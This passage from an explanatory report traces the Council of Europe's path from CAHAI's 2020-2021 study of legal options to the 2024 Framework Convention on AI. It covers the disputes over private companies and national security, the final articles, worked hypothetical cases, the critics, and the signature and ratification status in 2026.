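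States could instead amend existing treaties, such as Convention 108+ or the convention on cybercrime. National data protection authorities already existed and could take on AI as well. This might be the best option for the benefits claimant, since an amendment removing the word "solely" would deal directly with the official's hasty approval. But it would not address elections or systems that use no personal data, so states would have to amend several treaties to cover all the gaps. CAHAI also doubted that states would soon reopen Convention 108+, which they had finished only in 2018. It considered combining amendments with an ECHR protocol to supply both principles and enforcement, but expected the process to be too slow to keep up with AI.

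A new convention could cover every sector and set out specific rights and duties. CAHAI expected it to harmonise national rules and increase trust in AI products from other countries. Countries outside Europe could also join, as they had with the cybercrime convention, which had 64 parties in 2020 when the Council of Europe had 47 members.

CAHAI's main worry about a convention was that it might be too rigid. It warned that detailed obligations might be premature, and that states might refuse to sign or implement a text they found too prescriptive. If many states did accept rigid rules, the rules could hold back research that might save lives. CAHAI suggested keeping the obligations fairly general or choosing a framework convention.

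With a framework convention, states could agree on broad principles first and add protocols on particular subjects later, as they did with the Oviedo Convention and its protocol against human cloning. This flexibility makes agreement easier, and the Council of Europe eventually chose a framework convention. But CAHAI noted that every protocol needs its own ratifications, and that a growing number of texts could make compliance harder.

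The greater drawback is that individuals could not normally rely on such a treaty in court. The benefits claimant would gain nothing until the national parliament passed a law. If that law was vague, the claimant would still face the first gap on CAHAI's list, rights too general to apply predictably. A detailed convention would therefore fill the gaps best, but it was also the option states were least likely to accept.

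Soft law alone was the easiest option to adopt. The Committee of Ministers could issue a general recommendation on AI, or publish a guide to the relevant case law and update it regularly. CAHAI also suggested a European institute to measure how well AI systems perform, and a certification body like the Council of Europe's directorate for the quality of medicines. It saw these as useful additions to binding rules, not substitutes for them.

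A binding treaty would not guarantee results, because states cannot be forced to ratify it. CAHAI declined to predict how long negotiation and entry into force would take, suggesting anything from a couple of months to several years. It added that a treaty works only if enough states ratify it to create a level playing field, since AI products cross borders easily. Without support from countries outside the Council of Europe, such as the observer states, a new convention could add to the fragmentation it was meant to fix.

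## From the Study to the 2024 Convention

CAHAI dropped its caution about a treaty within a year of adopting the Study. Its final paper, the Council of Europe's *Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence* (2022), replaced the Study's "could include" with "should take the form of a legally binding transversal instrument". CAHAI adopted the paper at its last plenary, which ended on 2 December 2021.

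CAHAI gave few new reasons for the change. It stated that a binding instrument was the way to prevent or reduce AI's risks effectively, without comparing a treaty with the other options again. It did stress that AI's legal problems cross borders, and it recommended drafting the treaty so that states outside Europe could join. The drawback was that some of those states would accept only a weaker treaty.

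### The negotiations

The Committee of Ministers replaced CAHAI with the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), which held its first plenary in April 2022. According to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), the ministers instructed the CAI to draft a framework convention that would be "conducive to innovation" and contain "general common principles". They had therefore chosen the looser kind of treaty before the main negotiations began. The EU, eleven states from outside the Council of Europe, and 68 representatives of civil society and industry took part.

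*Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), which draws on interviews with participants, reports that the European Commission and the United States dominated the talks. The Commission wanted the treaty to fit the AI Act, which was still going through the EU's legislature, and slowed the talks until EU governments gave it a mandate in November 2022. Serious negotiation started only in spring 2023.

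Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, compared the drafts that became public. The first, from June 2022, covered AI systems run by public or private bodies. It also gave people affected by AI specific rights, such as access to records and human review of decisions. These provisions had disappeared by July 2023 and never returned. The July draft still contained a right to know that one is dealing with an AI system, but the final text replaced this with a duty on states to "seek to ensure" that people are told.

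Stoyanova concludes that the negotiators lowered the level of protection. But the CAI described the second draft, which was much like the first, as the work of its chair and secretariat, so states may never have agreed to the provisions that were later removed. The drafting group met in private, which makes it hard to tell which states objected. The secretariat told Stoyanova in April 2025 that the states' positions were not open to the public, so accounts of the disputes rest largely on leaks and interviews.

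One of the sharpest disputes was over private companies. The US would accept binding rules for public bodies and for companies acting on their behalf, but not for the private sector in general. Congress had not decided how to regulate AI, and the Biden administration could not go beyond existing law. US negotiators therefore wanted the treaty to cover companies only if a state opted to include them, while the Commission wanted it to cover them unless a state opted out. A plenary in January 2024 ended in stalemate, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024). The US, Canada, Israel, Japan and the UK threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to companies, though only the UK had a vote in the CAI.

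The final text largely follows the US position. It does not automatically apply the treaty's obligations to companies, except those acting for public authorities. But the Commission secured a requirement that every state address the risks other companies create and declare how it will do so.

The US and the EU reversed their usual roles on national security. US officials wanted the treaty to cover it, so that governments that abuse AI in the name of security could not join without accepting limits. EU governments had insisted on exempting national security from the AI Act, and they gave the Commission no mandate to include it in the treaty. The US gave way, so the common complaint that it watered down the treaty is only partly right.

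Civil society groups could speak in the plenary but could not join the drafting group. Biometric Update's *NGOs critical of biometrics technology excluded from process*, citing the news site Euractiv, reports that the US proposed shutting them out. Officials told Hoxtell that positions had been leaking and that states would speak more frankly among themselves. The groups received drafts but had little time to comment, and the confidentiality of the drafting group's papers made it hard for them to consult their members. Hoxtell credits them with some successes, such as the impact assessments in Article 16. But CAHAI had already proposed such assessments in 2021, so the groups may have saved the idea rather than introduced it.

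The CAI finished the text in March 2024. The Committee of Ministers adopted it on 17 May and opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September, when nine states and the EU signed.

### The final text

The Convention, which the Council of Europe (2024) published in its treaty series, has 36 articles. It requires states to make sure that activities throughout the life cycle of AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It sets out principles such as transparency, accountability, equality and reliability, and adds duties on remedies, risk management and supervision. It differs from CAHAI's proposals in several ways:

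| Subject | CAHAI's elements paper, 2021 | The Convention, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Private companies | Same coverage as public bodies | Each state either applies the treaty's principles and obligations to them or takes "other appropriate measures" (Article 3) |
| Individual rights | Some direct rights, alongside duties on states | Duties on states only |
| Human review | A right to human review of public-sector decisions that AI takes or informs, with exceptions | No explicit right, but "effective procedural guarantees" in line with existing law (Article 15) |
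| Risk classes | Categories such as low, high and unacceptable risk | No categories, but measures must reflect how severe and probable the harm is (Article 16) |
| Bans | Possible where a risk is objectively unacceptable | Each state assesses whether it needs any (Article 16) |
| National security | Left for further discussion | States need not apply the treaty, but other human rights law still binds them (Article 3) |
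| Monitoring | National supervisory authorities and a committee of the parties | Independent national oversight, regular reports and a Conference of the Parties (Articles 23, 24 and 26) |

CAHAI had qualified some of these proposals. For example, it favoured direct rights only "where feasible and necessary", so omitting them is less of a retreat than dropping equal coverage for companies.

CAHAI drew attention, when discussing bans, to biometric systems that lead to mass surveillance and to social scoring that decides who gets essential services. The Convention names no such uses. It requires each state to assess the need for a ban or other measures on uses that the state itself considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A state that considers social scoring compatible with all three therefore doesn't have to make this assessment for it.

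The Convention kept more of CAHAI's proposals on monitoring. Each state must have independent bodies with enough power and resources to oversee compliance, and must report on its measures within two years of joining. But the Conference of the Parties, which receives the reports, consists of the governments themselves. Its recommendations are not binding, and states must settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice.

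Many of the treaty's obligations are to "adopt or maintain" measures. According to the explanatory report, existing laws may be enough, and the measures may include guidance and other steps without legal force. A state might therefore ratify the treaty without passing any new law. CAHAI had argued for binding rules because voluntary ones were too weak, yet states may carry out this binding treaty partly by voluntary means. However, the report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, and a state whose measures plainly failed to protect people would still be in breach.

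The Convention could nevertheless help the benefits claimant whose payments an official suspended after a few seconds' review. A benefits office is a public authority, so the treaty applies to it in full. Under Article 14, people must get enough information to contest decisions "made or substantially informed" by an AI system that may significantly affect their human rights. The office could not avoid this duty by pointing to the official's approval, though it might be able to under Convention 108+. But each state may define "substantially informed" for itself, and the claimant would normally still need a national law to rely on in court.

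### An insurer's scoring tool

The treaty's protection is weaker when a private company makes the decision. Suppose an insurer uses an AI system to score applicants for disability cover based on their postcodes and shopping records, and rejects an applicant with a poor score without giving a reason. If the insurer were running a public scheme under contract, the treaty would apply as it does to the benefits office. But this insurer is acting for itself, so the applicant's protection depends on the choice the state makes under Article 3.

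Norway has declared that it will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to companies. In a state that ratifies on these terms, the applicant should be able to get enough information to contest the refusal and to complain to an authority, if the tool significantly affects human rights. The insurer's duties would still come from national law, because the treaty binds only states.

When it signed in May 2025, Ukraine declared that it would take unspecified "other appropriate measures" instead. A state that ratifies on these terms must still address the risks from the insurer's tool, and could pass a strict law to do so. But it could also encourage insurers to write a voluntary code, since the Council of Europe accepts "voluntary measures" in the explanatory report. If the insurer then ignored the code, the rejected applicant would be no better off than someone facing a company that ignores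 its own ethics charter. Laws on discrimination and data protection might help, but they already applied before the treaty.

Stoyanova finds the two options hard to distinguish, because states must take measures that serve the treaty's purpose either way. A government that wants to protect the applicant could use either. The choice matters more when a government wants to do as little as possible, because the second option does not list duties that its measures must meet. The treaty permits no reservations except a limited one for federal states, but states have little need for reservations when they have such a wide choice.

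### The critics and the negotiators' replies

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) had representatives in the EU's delegation. In a statement on 11 March 2024, the day the last negotiating session opened, the EDPS (2024) said it had supported a binding treaty from the start. But it called the draft a "missed opportunity to lay down a strong and effective legal framework" (quoted in CADE's *EU data watchdog expresses concerns over Council of Europe's AI treaty*).

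Civil society groups objected most to the exemptions. In ARTICLE 19's open letter *EU AI convention must not contain rights carve outs*, they asked states to cover the public and private sectors equally and to reject "blanket exemptions" for national security and defence. The CAI had little choice about exempting defence, which the Council of Europe's founding statute excludes from the organisation's scope, but no such rule required the exemption for national security.

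The Parliamentary Assembly (PACE), which had called for a treaty in 2020, was milder. Its legal affairs committee regretted in a report, PACE (2024), that the draft did not cover public and private actors equally. The committee wanted member states to apply the treaty fully to companies when they ratified it, and expected reporting and peer pressure to bring "advances over time". The Assembly adopted its opinion on the draft by 66 votes to none (*Towards the Final Adoption of the Framework Convention on AI*), with most members not voting.

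The negotiators' main defence is that a flexible treaty can attract more countries. Marija Pejčinović Burić, then the Council of Europe's Secretary General, presented the treaty as a standard "supported by states in different continents", according to Agence Europe's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on regulating AI*. European negotiators also told Hoxtell that a looser text would not weaken the AI Act, which would bind EU countries anyway. They were right, but the AI Act does not help people outside the EU, who had the most to gain from a strong treaty.

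China, India and Russia took no part in the negotiations. Countries that did not negotiate the treaty can join only after it enters into force, and only if every existing party agrees.

Stoyanova defends one of the omissions, arguing that the treaty lacks risk classes because it is more abstract than the AI Act, and that its obligations need not be weaker as a result. States must still match their measures to the risk, and can create their own classes. Stoyanova also expects the treaty's principles to influence how courts interpret human rights. The European Court of Human Rights often consults other Council of Europe treaties when it applies the ECHR, so the Convention might help people who bring cases there, even though it gives them no new rights.

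The negotiators also made it possible to strengthen the treaty later. The preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues, similar to the binding or non-binding texts CAHAI had proposed for particular sectors. But each protocol would need its own ratifications. Amending the Convention itself would be harder, because an amendment takes effect only when all the parties have accepted it, so a single government could block an amendment to cover companies more fully.

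HUDERIA is a method for assessing an AI system's impact on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe developed it with the Alan Turing Institute, and the CAI published it in November 2024. States can use it to carry out the risk management that Article 16 requires, but its use is optional.

In the elements paper, CAHAI proposed a short initial review of every system, with a full assessment only where there were clear signs of risk. The insurer would first identify the rights at stake, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination. It would then estimate how likely and severe the harm was, and establish who was responsible for preventing it. Finally, it would choose safeguards, such as removing shopping records from the data, and keep checking whether they worked. CAHAI wanted people the system might harm to take part, especially where the harm could be severe.

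Such an assessment might reveal that the tool unfairly rejects disabled applicants. But unless national law required otherwise, the insurer could skip the assessment or ignore its results. HUDERIA is soft law and has the same weakness that CAHAI found in ethics guidelines. Hoxtell reports that the Council of Europe has tested the method with several states and held a training course in June 2025 for 100 participants from 30 countries. This shows interest in the method, but not that it prevents harm.

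### Signatures and ratifications

The Convention was still not in force in late 2026. By 23 October, 20 states and the EU had signed it, according to the Dutch government's Treaty Database (*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). Only the EU had ratified it. It did so on 15 May 2026, at a meeting of the Committee of Ministers in Chișinău, Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026).

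The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them by member states of the Council of Europe. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, so four more are needed. Once these conditions are met, three months must pass, and the treaty enters into force on the first day of the following month. Some websites wrongly state that this happened in 2025 or 2026. Even if four states had ratified on 24 October 2026, the earliest possible date would have been 1 February 2027.

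Fifteen of the 19 member states outside the EU have signed. The exceptions are Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Turkey. No EU country has signed separately, because the EU signed on behalf of all 27. The three member states needed for the treaty to enter into force will therefore probably have to come from the fifteen that have signed.

Only Norway, Ukraine and the EU have declared how they will deal with companies. The EU will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to companies through the AI Act and, where relevant, other EU law. The Convention therefore adds little to the law on companies inside the EU. Where protection depends on the AI Act's postponed high-risk rules, people must wait for those rules to apply, even if the Convention enters into force sooner.

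The other non-European signatories are Canada, Israel, Japan, Uruguay and the United States. The US signed on the first day, under President Biden, but has not ratified. Hoxtell considers ratification under President Trump "highly unlikely". Other countries may therefore be left with the loose rules on companies that the US demanded, even though the treaty does not bind the US.
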